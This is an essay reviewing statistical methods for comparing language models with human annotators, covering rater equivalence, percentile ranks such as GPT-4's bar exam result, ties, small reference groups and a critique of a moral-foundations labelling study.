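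Calderon and colleagues offer three ways to protect minority opinions in subjective tasks such as identifying hate speech. Researchers can give more weight to items that a single rater flagged as a problem, to raters who are more sensitive or belong to a minority group, or to particular labels, such as hate speech.

The second option can backfire. In the earlier example, A, B and C found the comment acceptable and D did not. If D's label has a weight of 3, a model that says no beats A, B and C, because it matches 3/5 of the remaining weight and each of them matches only 2/5. This is the intended effect, but this version of the test also weights each win in the winning rate by the weight of the rater beaten. A model that always agrees with A, B and C will beat D, and that one win counts for half the total weight, which is enough to pass. A team that wants to protect D's view should therefore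 use the weights when measuring agreement but leave them out of the winning rate.

### Agreement with students and with crowd workers

Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three doctoral students label texts from 14 political science studies. They compared how well models agreed with people and how well people agreed with one another, but set no pass mark. From each study, they took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning, and drew 100 texts at random. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The students, who were also the paper's authors, had training in political science but none in these particular tasks, and they did not discuss difficult texts.

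Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, where they agreed no better than chance. The table gives average alpha for the seven questions with the highest human agreement and the seven with the lowest. It leaves out Mistral 7B, which did clearly worse than the other models.

| Questions | Students with one another | Models with students |
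|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

On the harder questions, each of these 12 models agreed with the students at least as well as the students agreed with one another. That doesn't necessarily make the models better readers, because a model that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random person more often than two random people agree with each other.

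Nakamura and colleagues also set aside one student at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. On the questions with higher agreement, the models' average agreement with the student set aside was 0.89 when the other two agreed and 0.66 when they didn't. The models disagreed more with one another on texts that divided the students. Two labels drawn at random from the 13 models' answers differed 7.5 percent of the time when all three students agreed and 25 percent of the time when they split.

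The researchers tested whether better instructions would help by rewriting those for one question, whether a text was about the domestic politics of an adversary country. They added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the students reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The increase among the students may overstate the benefit, because they had written the new rules themselves and were labelling the same texts for the second time.

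The researchers then recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States. Each labelled 20 texts for one question, half from those the models had agreed on most and half from those they had agreed on least. The crowd workers also disagreed more on the contested texts, but they consistently agreed with the students less than the models did. The same models therefore appear better than humans when compared with the crowd workers, but about equal to humans when compared with the students.

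Nakamura and colleagues call models and people "observationally equivalent", and their figures support this for average agreement with untrained readers. They acknowledge that people who had practised together would probably agree more, which would raise the human standard. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the instructions, which might have made them easier for models to follow, though the main results held for three studies that had their own detailed instructions. Equal averages don't rule out a consistent bias, since a model could agree with each reader about as often as the readers agree with each other and still answer yes too often.

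### Power curves and rater equivalence

A model that agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another could replace one rater. But many projects use several raters per item, and a panel usually does better than any of its members.

Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, used the term "number needed to beat" for the number of people it takes to match GPT-4. The study measured it on four sets of human judgments about English from psycholinguistics. The number was above one on all four sets, but in some cases it was as low as two. Combining GPT-4's answers with people's worked better than using either alone.

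In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) had eight research assistants and GPT-4 rate 30 statements from online discussions on four criteria, including whether the speaker supported a point with examples and whether the idea was new. GPT-4 did better than single assistants when measured against the average of the other assistants' ratings. Pairs of assistants did better than GPT-4 on the criterion about examples, and groups of three did better on all four criteria.

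*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* turns this comparison into a general method. For each item, the researchers set aside one rater's label. They draw a panel of a given size from the other raters, combine its labels into one answer, and score that answer against the label they set aside. They repeat this for many random divisions of the raters and average the scores, then do the same for larger panels. Plotting the average score against panel size gives the power curve.

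They also score the model against the labels they set aside. Rater equivalence is the panel size at which the power curve first reaches the model's score. It can be a fraction. For example, 1.96 raters means two people for 96 percent of the items and one person for the rest.

On the earlier test, where 80 percent of people give the popular answer to each item, one rater agrees with the held-out label 68 percent of the time. The majority of a panel of three agrees with it 74 percent of the time and the majority of five 77 percent, and no panel can exceed 80 percent. A model that scores 75 percent falls between panels of three and five, and one that scores 79 percent falls between panels of nine and eleven. Agreement rises more slowly as panels grow, so near 80 percent a small gain in score, or a small error in measuring it, greatly changes the equivalent panel size.

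A 2017 program detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, each of which had labels from 10 to 20 raters. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* puts the program's rater equivalence, the number of raters whose combined judgment would score as well, at 7.63. The margin of error is wide because the program's score fell on a flat part of the curve relating score to number of raters. The program's developers had concluded that it did better than three people but worse than five. They had scored it against the majority of ten raters and used a different sample of comments and different scores. The later analysis scored it against one rater at a time, using cross-entropy, after adjusting its stated probabilities to match how often people had labelled such comments as attacks. Without that adjustment, its rater equivalence was 4.24.

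Rater equivalence can also show that a model has learned almost nothing. A program for judging the credibility of news events had a rater equivalence of only 0.48, although its reported precision and recall were 50 to 75 percent. Raters called about 80 percent of the events "certainly accurate", and using the program's output was barely better than assuming an 80 percent chance of that rating for every event. Asking one person about slightly fewer than half the events, and assuming 80 percent for the rest, would have worked just as well.

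### Why a weak rule for combining labels flatters the model

Rater equivalence depends on how well the researchers combine the panel's labels. If they do this badly, the panel scores lower, so it takes more people to match the model, and the model looks better than it is.

The problem is worst when the score requires probabilities. If the prediction is the panel's own shares, a single rater's "toxic" becomes a prediction of 100 percent, which cross-entropy penalizes severely when the next person disagrees. A better rule uses the frequency of each label on other items with the same pattern of labels. If a single "toxic" is followed by another "toxic" 68 percent of the time, the prediction is 68 percent. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* calls this method the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner because it ignores who gave which label. The paper proves that, with enough items, no other rule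 gives panels a better expected cross-entropy.

The table compares the two rules on the same 80 percent test, with "yes" the popular answer on half the items. The figures are average log loss in bits, so lower is better. The panel's shares are kept between 1 and 99 percent so that the loss is never infinite.

| Panel size | Predicting the panel's own shares | Predicting from similar items |
|---|---|---|
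| 1 | 2.14 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

A model that always answers "50 percent" has a loss of exactly 1 bit. Under the first rule, it does better than panels of four, so its rater equivalence would be nearly five. Under the second, a single rater does better than the model, so the model's rater equivalence is zero.

Real data show the same effect. In one case study, people saw two images from Reddit and said which they preferred, and the "model" was the site's vote count. Most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. The vote count predicted a person's preference about as well as 2.39 people did with the better rule, and about as well as 11.41 people did with the panel's own shares.

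### How many people a panel of models is worth

Li and colleagues used a simpler measure of panel size. They compared the squared error of a group of models with the error that randomly chosen people would have. This measure requires no rule for combining labels into one answer.

Suppose the human distribution for an item is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Someone who chooses the first label gives the distribution (1, 0, 0), whose squared distance from the human one is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Someone who chooses the second label is at a distance of 0.86, and someone who chooses the third is at 1.26. Because 60, 30 and 10 percent of people make these choices, the expected error of one random person is

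$$0.6\times0.26+0.3\times0.86+0.1\times1.26=0.54$$

The sampling error of a one-person panel is $1-\sum_k h_k^2$, where $h_k$ is the share of people who choose label *k*. Here it is 0.54, and for a panel of *m* people it is 0.54/*m*. A model that always gives the most common label has an error of 0.26. The two errors are equal when *m* = 2.08, so the model is as accurate as a panel of about 2.1 people.

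For a whole test, Li and colleagues first average each kind of error over all the items and then divide:

$$\nu = \frac{\text{average of } 1-\sum_k h_k^2}{\text{average of } \sum_k (\bar p_k - h_k)^2}$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the share of models that chose label *k*. Thirty-two identical models that all choose the first label still count as 2.1 people. If half of them chose the first label and half the second, the error would fall to 0.06 and the group would count as nine people. Disagreement among the models reduces the error only if it resembles the disagreement among human raters.

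Mistakes on clear items lower a model's score sharply, because people make no errors on them. If we add to the example an item on which everyone agrees, a model that gets both of the original majority labels right still counts as 2.1 people if it also gets the new item right, but as only a quarter of a person if it gets that item wrong.

The number of raters a model is worth also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose people split 60, 30 and 10 percent on every item, but the most popular label varies between items. A model that always picks the most popular label is worth 2.1 raters by squared error. Measured by agreement with one rater, it scores 60 percent, which no finite panel can match on average, so its rater equivalence is infinite. Measured by cross-entropy, its loss is infinite if it gives its answer with complete certainty, which makes it worse than having no raters at all.

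Li and colleagues took 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI and collected one answer per item from each of 32 models. The models came from ten developers and included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For toxicity, the researchers used another group of 32 models and 1,000 online comments with at least 50 human ratings each.

| Task | People matched by 32 models |
|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.30 |
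| SNLI | 3.75 |
| Choosing an explanation for a story | 3.45 |
| Toxicity | 1.49 |

Adding more models helps so little because they share errors. The published figures for MNLI imply that pooling *m* models drawn at random from the 32 gives an average error of about 0.19 + 0.24/*m*, while pooling *m* people gives 0.45/*m*. One model is therefore about as close to the human distribution as one person. But as *m* grows, the error for people approaches zero, while the error for models approaches about 0.19. Even an unlimited number of similar models would do no better than about 2.4 people on MNLI, 4.0 on SNLI and 3.7 on the story task.

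Li and colleagues also measure how varied the models' errors are. This second measure gives higher numbers, at 4.24 for MNLI, 6.46 for SNLI, 6.50 for the story task and 2.84 for toxicity. Models can be wrong in many different ways and still be far from the human distribution, so these figures don't mean that the models match the answers of that many people.

Choosing the right models helped more than adding models. The five most accurate models on MNLI were together worth 2.1 people. Replacing two of them with less accurate models whose errors overlapped less with the others' raised this to about 2.5 and slightly improved the group's accuracy. That was more than all 32 models were worth together. Li and colleagues chose the replacements and measured the gain on the same items, so the gain would probably be smaller on new items.

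## Computing a model's percentile among human raters

While rater equivalence compares a model with panels, a percentile rank compares it with individual people. It is the share of them that the model outscores, and it is the figure behind claims such as "top 25 percent of raters". Computing one takes five steps:

1. Choose the reference group, the people whose scores will form the scale.
2. Score each of those people and the model by the same rule on the same items.
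3. Fix a rule for ties.
4. Count how many people the model outscores, and divide by the size of the group.
5. Attach an interval that reflects the uncertainty.

Suppose a model scores higher than 17 of 24 raters, the same as two, and lower than five. If each tie counts as half a win, its percentile rank is 100 × (17 + 1)/24 = 75. The result depends heavily on the steps other than this calculation.

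### The reference group and GPT-4's bar exam

A score's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. Timmerman, Voncken and Albers note in *A Tutorial on Regression-Based Norming of Psychological Tests With GAMLSS* that a psychological test typically has several reference populations. A well-known dispute about an AI model's percentile centred on which reference population to use.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 298 out of 400 for GPT-4 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. It places this score at about the 90th percentile and the earlier GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th. The report cites score distributions for other exams but not for this one, and the organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles.

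*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's reported 90th percentile roughly matched a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than July's candidates. On the latest available July chart, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

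About 23 percent of July candidates are retaking the exam, so Martínez estimated GPT-4's rank among first-time candidates and among those who passed. He had no full score distribution for either group. He assumed first-timers' scores follow a bell curve, took the mean from official data, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
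|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. By Martínez's estimates, 31 percent of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 percent score below 298. So of every 69 who pass, 31 score below GPT-4, which is 45 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 48 percent, which is its figure for a score of 300.)

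GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last row is the right one for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and the third is the right one for comparing it with first-time test takers. The first row seems useful only for comparing it with a group that mostly failed the previous exam. The researchers who ran GPT-4's exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, a 2023 news report.

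Rater pools pose the same problem. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the crowd workers differed from the doctoral students, so "the 75th percentile of raters" means little unless the researchers say who the raters were.

### The same items and the same scoring rule

Half of the marks on the bar exam come from essays. State graders are trained, follow a detailed guide for each question, and first mark 30 essays to make sure that they apply the same standard. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays instead compared them with passing sample answers from Maryland, without knowing what marks those answers had received. Independent lawyers who graded samples blind gave marks at least as high, but apparently they didn't have the official guides either. Martínez does not show that the grading was generous, but he shows that if the essays deserved 9 points fewer out of 200, their rank among July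 candidates would fall from the 48th percentile to the 31st.

The people and the model may also answer different questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test of knowledge about human pathogens, and SecureBio, which developed the test, says that a score of 31 percent is above the median for expert biologists. But the experts answered only questions chosen to suit their specialities, as the report acknowledges, while the model's score covers the whole test. Scoring the model on each expert's questions and counting how many experts it outscores would give a proper percentile.

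Whether a model beats the human average can depend on the testing conditions, even when the questions are the same. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people and 20 models on 960 questions about images. People averaged 67 percent when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81 percent when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the models beat the human average in the first condition, but only six did in the second.

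A common mistake in labelling studies is to count a rater's own vote towards the standard used to score that rater. Suppose three raters each give the popular answer to a yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time. Each agrees with the majority of the three on 84 percent of items, partly because their own vote helps to form it. A fourth person who also gives the popular answer 80 percent of the time, but whose vote isn't counted, agrees with that majority on only 74 percent. A model that performs like the fourth person would probably rank below all three raters. A leave-one-out comparison avoids this by leaving out each rater's own vote when scoring them.

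### Ties

Raters often tie, especially on short tests. John Crawford's *Proposed reporting standards for percentile norms in neuropsychology* lists three definitions of a percentile in common use. One counts only the people who scored lower. The other two also count people who tied, either all of them or half. The model that outscored 17 of 24 raters and tied with two is at the 71st, 79th or 75th percentile under these definitions, respectively.

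Crawford prefers the third definition, which Humphris, Crawford and colleagues (2013), in *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator*, write as

$$\text{percentile rank} = \frac{m + 0.5k}{N} \times 100$$

Here *m* is the number of people who scored lower, *k* is the number who got the same score, and *N* is the size of the group. The usual reason for counting half of the ties is that the scale is too coarse to separate those people. A test with more items would separate most of them, and with no further information the best guess is that half would score lower.

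How ties are counted can matter a great deal when many people get the top score. GPT-4 got a 5, the highest possible grade, on the Advanced Placement exam in biology, which American high-school students take for college credit. Because 15 percent of students also got a 5, OpenAI plotted this result at the 85th percentile. Counting all the tied students as below GPT-4 would put it at the 100th percentile, and counting half of them would put it at the 92.5th. GPT-4 also got a 5 in microeconomics and in environmental science, where the lower ends of its ranges were the 82nd and 91st percentiles. These differ only because a larger share of students got a 5 in microeconomics.

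### Small pools

A model's percentile among 24 raters estimates its percentile among all the people they represent. If the 24 are a random sample, the number of raters the model beats follows a binomial distribution, so researchers can use the usual confidence interval for a proportion.

The Agresti–Coull method is roughly the same as adding two wins and two losses before calculating the interval. In the example above, 18 wins out of 24 become 20 out of 28, or 71 percent, with a standard error of 8.5 points and a 95 percent interval of 55 to 88 percent. *National Norms and Differential Item Functioning Tests of the Parent-Report MFQ*, which gives norms for a questionnaire about children, uses this method because the older Clopper–Pearson method is more conservative. In our example, Clopper–Pearson gives an interval of 53 to 90 percent. By either method, the model in the "top 25 percent of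 raters" might be only slightly better than the typical person in the population.

Ties widen the interval further. In an example by Humphris and colleagues, 89 people out of 100 score lower than a patient and two get the same score, which gives a percentile rank of 90 and an interval from 82 to 95. If 85 score lower and ten get the same score, the rank is still 90, but the interval is from 80 to 97.

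A model that beats everyone in the sample has a percentile rank of 100, which sounds as if no uncertainty remained. But if a model outscores a share *p* of the population, it will beat all *n* people in a random sample with probability $p^n$. The lowest share that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this probability is 5 percent:

$$p^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

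| People in the sample, all outscored | Share of the population outscored, at least |
|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 23 | 88% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 555 | 99.5% |

A model that beats all six raters could therefore still lose to almost two in five people. Many reference groups are not much larger. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models have various kinds of awareness, tested 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers on 153 of its 14,381 questions. It compared models with the average of each group, which 12 people are enough to estimate roughly. If it had instead reported that a model beat all 12 engineers, that result would have shown only that the model would beat at least 78 percent of such engineers.

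All these intervals assume random sampling, so they don't include the error from using an unrepresentative group of raters, such as colleagues or the crowd workers who accepted the job.

### Noise in the human scores

A rater's score on one test also differs by chance from their average over many tests. If someone agrees with other people 80 percent of the time in the long run, their score on a set of 100 items has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, by the usual formula for the standard error. This noise spreads out raters' scores, which moves a model's percentile towards the middle.

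Suppose raters' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and chance adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points when scores are based on 100 items. The variances add, so the recorded scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ points. A model whose long-run score is 5 points above the mean is one standard deviation above the mean of the recorded scores, at the 84th percentile of a bell curve. Compared with the raters' long-run scores, it is 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, at the 95th percentile. With 400 items, the noise would fall to 2 points and the model would be at the 92nd percentile of recorded scores.

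For a model below the average, the error instead makes the percentile too high. A model 5 points below the mean appears at the 16th percentile but should be at the 5th.

The 84th percentile is still the right figure for how often a model that scores exactly 5 points above the mean would outscore a random person on a single test. But claims about models usually concern people's ability, so researchers need to estimate the noise in people's scores. They can split the items into two halves, score each rater on both, and see how closely the two scores match.

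The model's own score is noisy too. On the same 100-item test, its score will often land anywhere from 1 to 9 points above the mean, so its apparent rank could range from the 58th to the 96th percentile. Running the model again on the same items averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the luck of which items are in the test. Voncken, Albers and Timmerman argue in *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores* (2018) that the interval around such a score should also include the uncertainty from sampling the reference group.

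### Crowded scores

When many raters have similar scores, a small gain moves a model past many of them. If raters' agreement rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a model that starts at the mean and gets one more item right out of 100 moves from the 50th percentile to the 69th.

The bar exam shows the same effect on a larger scale. The table gives some of Martínez's percentiles for scores 10 points apart.

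| Score | July candidates | First-time candidates | Candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 48 | 41 | 15 |
| 290 | 59 | 53 | 31 |
| 300 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 350 | 99+ | 96 | 94 |
| 360 | 99+ | 98 | 97 |

Raising a score from 290 to 300 moves a candidate up 17 ranks among those who passed, but only three ranks from 350 to 360. Percentile gains at different points on the scale are therefore not comparable, and a large jump in rank between two versions of a model may reflect a small improvement in its answers.

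Where many human scores are close together, researchers' minor choices also have large effects on the model's percentile. Martínez tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions with two prompts. The first was only an instruction to answer the question, while the second described the task as taking the bar exam and included sample questions with explained answers. GPT-4's accuracy was 71 percent with the first prompt and 80 percent with the second, which moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates. This change of 23 percentile points is larger than the change in GPT-4's percentile on the whole exam when the reference group is switched from first-time candidates to those who passed.

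### Standards for human baselines

Many papers omit details readers need to check a comparison between models and people. Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. Fifty-two reported no human score, 28 gave one without saying how many people it came from, and only one stated a time limit.

Wei and colleagues published recommendations on human baselines in 2025. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on them for a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. It asks developers to report:

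- how many people took part, what their qualifications were, and how the researchers recruited them
- the people's scores, with a measure of uncertainty
- any differences between the human test and the model's test, such as a shorter set of questions
- how much time people had, what resources they could use, and what motivated them to do well.

McCaslin and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues, also say that researchers should ideally use a power calculation to determine how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. They warn that rushed or poorly motivated participants will score too low, which makes a model look more capable, and in their field more dangerous, than it is. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

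Kang and colleagues also make recommendations for questions about images. The main one is to let people read the question first and look at the image at their own pace, because this is closest to how models are tested. They also ask researchers to report how many people answered each item and how well they agreed. Neither list covers ties, so anyone who reports a percentile should also follow Crawford's advice to state which definition they used.

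In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) make percentiles the main unit of measurement. They would test AI systems on ten broad abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and report the share of people a system outperforms on each. The reference group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.

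This is a more careful choice of people than most studies make, but the proposal doesn't say how many there should be. It lists the quality of the tasks, whether they measure the intended ability, and randomness in the system's answers as the main sources of uncertainty, but not the size of the human sample. It also discusses systems at the 99th percentile on all ten abilities. Supporting that claim with 95 percent confidence for even one ability would require a sample of at least 299 people, even if the system outscored all of them.

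Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. This is true when estimating the score that the best person in the population would get. The share of the population that the system outscores is easier to estimate, because the formula for small pools gives a lower limit on that share without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

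### When another figure is more useful

If a task has a standard to meet, the raw score matters more than the rank. GPT-4's score of 298 was 28 points above the most common pass mark, so whichever group it was compared with, it would have passed unless the essay grades were badly wrong. Its rank among people who passed is also less informative than it seems, because candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass. Martínez points out that the law school entrance exam is different, because a higher score improves an applicant's chances of admission.

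Where no such standard exists, an effect size avoids some of the problems with ranks. It is the model's score minus the human mean, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. On Martínez's assumptions, GPT-4 was about 0.3 standard deviations above the average first-time candidate. That lead is modest, which is clear from "62nd percentile" but not from "90th". An effect size is most useful when a model beats everyone. If one model outscores all 23 raters by half a point and another does so by ten points, both have a percentile rank of 100, but their effect sizes differ greatly. Noise still affects effect sizes, though. In the earlier example, the model is 1 standard deviation above the mean on the recorded scores and 1.67 on the long-run ones.

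For a team deciding whether a model can replace a panel, rater equivalence is more useful than percentile rank. In the earlier example, where every rater gives the popular answer 80 percent of the time, each rater's long-run agreement with another person is 68 percent. A model that scores 71 percent therefore has a long-run percentile rank of 100, but the majority answer of any three raters would score 74 percent.

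## Ranking language models among raters of moral content

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) compared how well three language models and nearly 700 people detected moral concerns in tweets, news passages and Reddit comments. They concluded that the models typically rank among the top 25 percent of raters and miss far less moral content than people do. Landowska's university publicised the finding in *Does AI have a "better conscience" than we do?* The article describes Moralytics, a platform the two researchers are developing for organisations that want to test the moral sensitivity of their AI systems.

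### Moral foundations and the three corpora

The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns found in every culture. The original version has five foundations: care (against harm), fairness (against cheating), loyalty (against betrayal), authority (against subversion) and sanctity, or purity (against degradation). A post about the heartbreak of seeing children separated from their families expresses care, and a call to respect one's elders expresses authority. A text can express several foundations or none. Raters only have to recognise a moral concern, not decide whether it is justified.

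The texts and human labels came from three existing collections.

| Corpus | Texts | Raters | Labels | Labels per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 33,686 | 23 trained raters | 128,454 | 3.8 |
| News | 54,867 | 654 crowd workers | 73,001 | 1.3 |
| Reddit | 17,885 | 6 trained raters | 61,226 | 3.4 |

The tweets come from *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) and cover seven areas of public debate. The Reddit comments concern US politics, French politics and everyday moral life, and the news passages come from large American outlets.

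The three models were DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, both from 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Skorski and Landowska told each model that it was an expert in moral psychology and asked it to mark each of the five foundations true or false for one text at a time. They also report results for GPT-5 mini, but only on the news passages.

### A hidden correct label for every text

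People often disagreed about these texts, so Skorski and Landowska needed a standard for scoring both people and models. Instead of taking a majority vote, they used a latent-truth model. This kind of statistical model assumes that every text has one correct label, which nobody observes, and estimates that label together with each rater's error rates. Their version follows the Dawid–Skene model, in which the probability that text *i* has the correct label *k* is

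$$\Pr(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{jk,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of all texts whose correct label is *k*. The term $\theta_{jk,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that rater *j* would give the recorded label $y_{ij}$ if *k* were correct. The product runs over everyone who labelled the text.

Suppose 20 percent of texts express care. A rater detects it in 50 percent of the texts that express it, and wrongly sees it in 10 percent of the others. If this rater says no to a text, the probability that the text expresses care falls from 20 percent to 12 percent:

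$$\frac{0.2\times0.5}{0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.9}=0.12$$

Nobody knows these rates beforehand, so the software searches for the shares and error rates that best explain all the recorded labels. As a result, a rater who usually agrees with other reliable raters has more influence on the estimated truth.

The search also needs starting assumptions, called priors. Skorski and Landowska assumed nothing about how common each foundation is. For raters they used a Dirichlet prior with parameters 2 and 0.5, which amounts to expecting each rater to be right 80 percent of the time (2/2.5). This expectation carries about as much weight as two or three labels, so a rater's own labels soon outweigh it.

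Compared with majority voting, the method gives careless raters less influence and makes use of texts with tied votes. It works best when a question has a factual answer that some raters are better at finding.

To rank each language model, Skorski and Landowska added its labels to the human ones as another rater's and refitted the whole statistical model, separately for each language model. They then scored every rater by balanced accuracy, which averages two figures: the share of texts with a foundation in which the rater detected it, and the share of texts without it in which the rater correctly did not.

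### Percentiles and error rates

The table gives the published percentiles. The last column is for detecting any moral content at all.

| Corpus and model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 71 | 79 | 83 | 100 | 50 |
| Twitter: DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 71 | 79 | 88 | 92 | 54 |
| Twitter: Llama 4 Maverick | 63 | 71 | 75 | 79 | 96 | 42 |
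| News: Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 91 | 78 | 75 | 84 | 95 |
| News: DeepSeek-V3 | 98 | 85 | 93 | 89 | 77 | 100 |
| News: Llama 4 Maverick | 98 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 86 | 100 |
| News: GPT-5 mini | 81 | 76 | 45 | 46 | 49 | 92 |
| Reddit: Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 57 |
| Reddit: DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 43 | 86 | 86 | 100 | 14 |
| Reddit: Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 43 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 14 |

For single foundations, the three main models reached the 75th percentile or higher in 38 of 45 cases, so "top 25 percent" is a fair summary. Their balanced accuracy averaged between 81 and 84 percent on each corpus, while the human averages for single foundations ranged from 62 to 76 percent. GPT-5 mini was close to the middle of the human range on loyalty, authority and sanctity.

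None of the models reached the top quarter at detecting whether a Twitter or Reddit post had any moral content. They did on news, but Skorski and Landowska call this category unreliable for news because the news labels record only where people saw moral content.

The Reddit percentiles are all in sevenths, so the reference group seems to have been six raters plus the model itself, although *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) reports 27 Reddit raters. On that reading, the 14th percentile means last of seven, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick outscored none of the six people at detecting any moral content and only two of them at detecting fairness. With so few raters, the margin of error is wide, even for a model that outscored everyone.

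Skorski and Landowska also compared two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to detect a foundation that the text expresses, and a false alarm is a claim to see one that isn't there. Averaging their published rates over the five foundations and the three main models gives these figures:

| Corpus | Human misses | Model misses | Human false alarms | Model false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 51% | 18% | 8% | 19% |
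| News | 58% | 23% | 15% | 13% |
| Reddit | 50% | 15% | 6% | 17% |

The models' false-alarm rate averaged 16 percent across all three corpora, compared with 10 percent for people. The paper describes this as slightly higher, but the models' rate was more than twice the human rate on Twitter and almost three times the human rate on Reddit.

These false alarms probably help explain the poor results for "any moral content". If errors were independent across foundations, a model with a false alarm rate of 17 percent for each foundation would raise at least one false alarm on 61 percent of texts with no moral content. A person with a rate of 6 percent would do so on 27 percent. Real errors overlap, so both figures are too high, but the model should still raise false alarms on more texts than the person.

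Balanced accuracy also favours the models because it gives the same weight to texts with a foundation and texts without it, however rare the foundation is. On the Reddit comments, the model's balanced accuracy is 84 percent and the average person's is 72 percent. But if one comment in ten expressed loyalty, the same error rates would mean that the person labels 90 percent of all comments correctly and the model only 83 percent. At these rates, people label more comments correctly than the model whenever fewer than about 24 percent of the comments express the foundation.

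A platform mainly worried about missing harmful posts may still prefer the model. The university's article makes this case by comparing the models to a security guard who checks too many people rather than too few.

### Disagreement treated as error

Skorski and Landowska present their method as an alternative to a fixed ground truth, since it gives a probability for each label instead of a verdict. But the probability expresses uncertainty about which single answer is correct, whereas a soft label estimates the share of people who would give each answer.

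Suppose ten people read a comment and six say that it expresses sanctity. Each is right 80 percent of the time, and the prior probability that the comment expresses sanctity is 50 percent. Every yes multiplies the odds by four and every no divides them by four, so six yeses and four noes give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 percent. With a hundred people divided 60 to 40, the probability would be almost 100 percent. The soft label is 60 percent in both cases. As raters are added in the same proportion, the latent-truth model assigns a higher probability to the minority being mistaken, even if the population is permanently divided.

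Whether it is reasonable to rank language models among raters of moral content depends on whether moral labels can be correct. Researchers who collect such labels have doubted that they can. The coding guide in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024), a collection of Chinese social media posts, warns raters that the "true accuracy of a code cannot be determined objectively". It also treats low agreement among trained raters as a sign that the link between a text and a moral foundation may be weak or even illusory.

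Some apparent misses by human raters may also result from their instructions. Under the Twitter corpus's guidelines, raters were to use weak signals of moral sentiment but avoid unfounded speculation about what an author meant. The language models received no such warning. If people passed over a faint hint because of their instructions and a model flagged it, they were following different rules, and scoring both against one answer would be unfair.

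For evidence outside the statistics, Skorski and Landowska picked posts in which a model had flagged much more moral content than people had, and an independent expert sided with the model in most cases. This is useful evidence that people miss moral content, although one expert's opinion is only one more label. Because the check covered only posts on which the models flagged more, it could not show how often people were right to flag something that a model missed.

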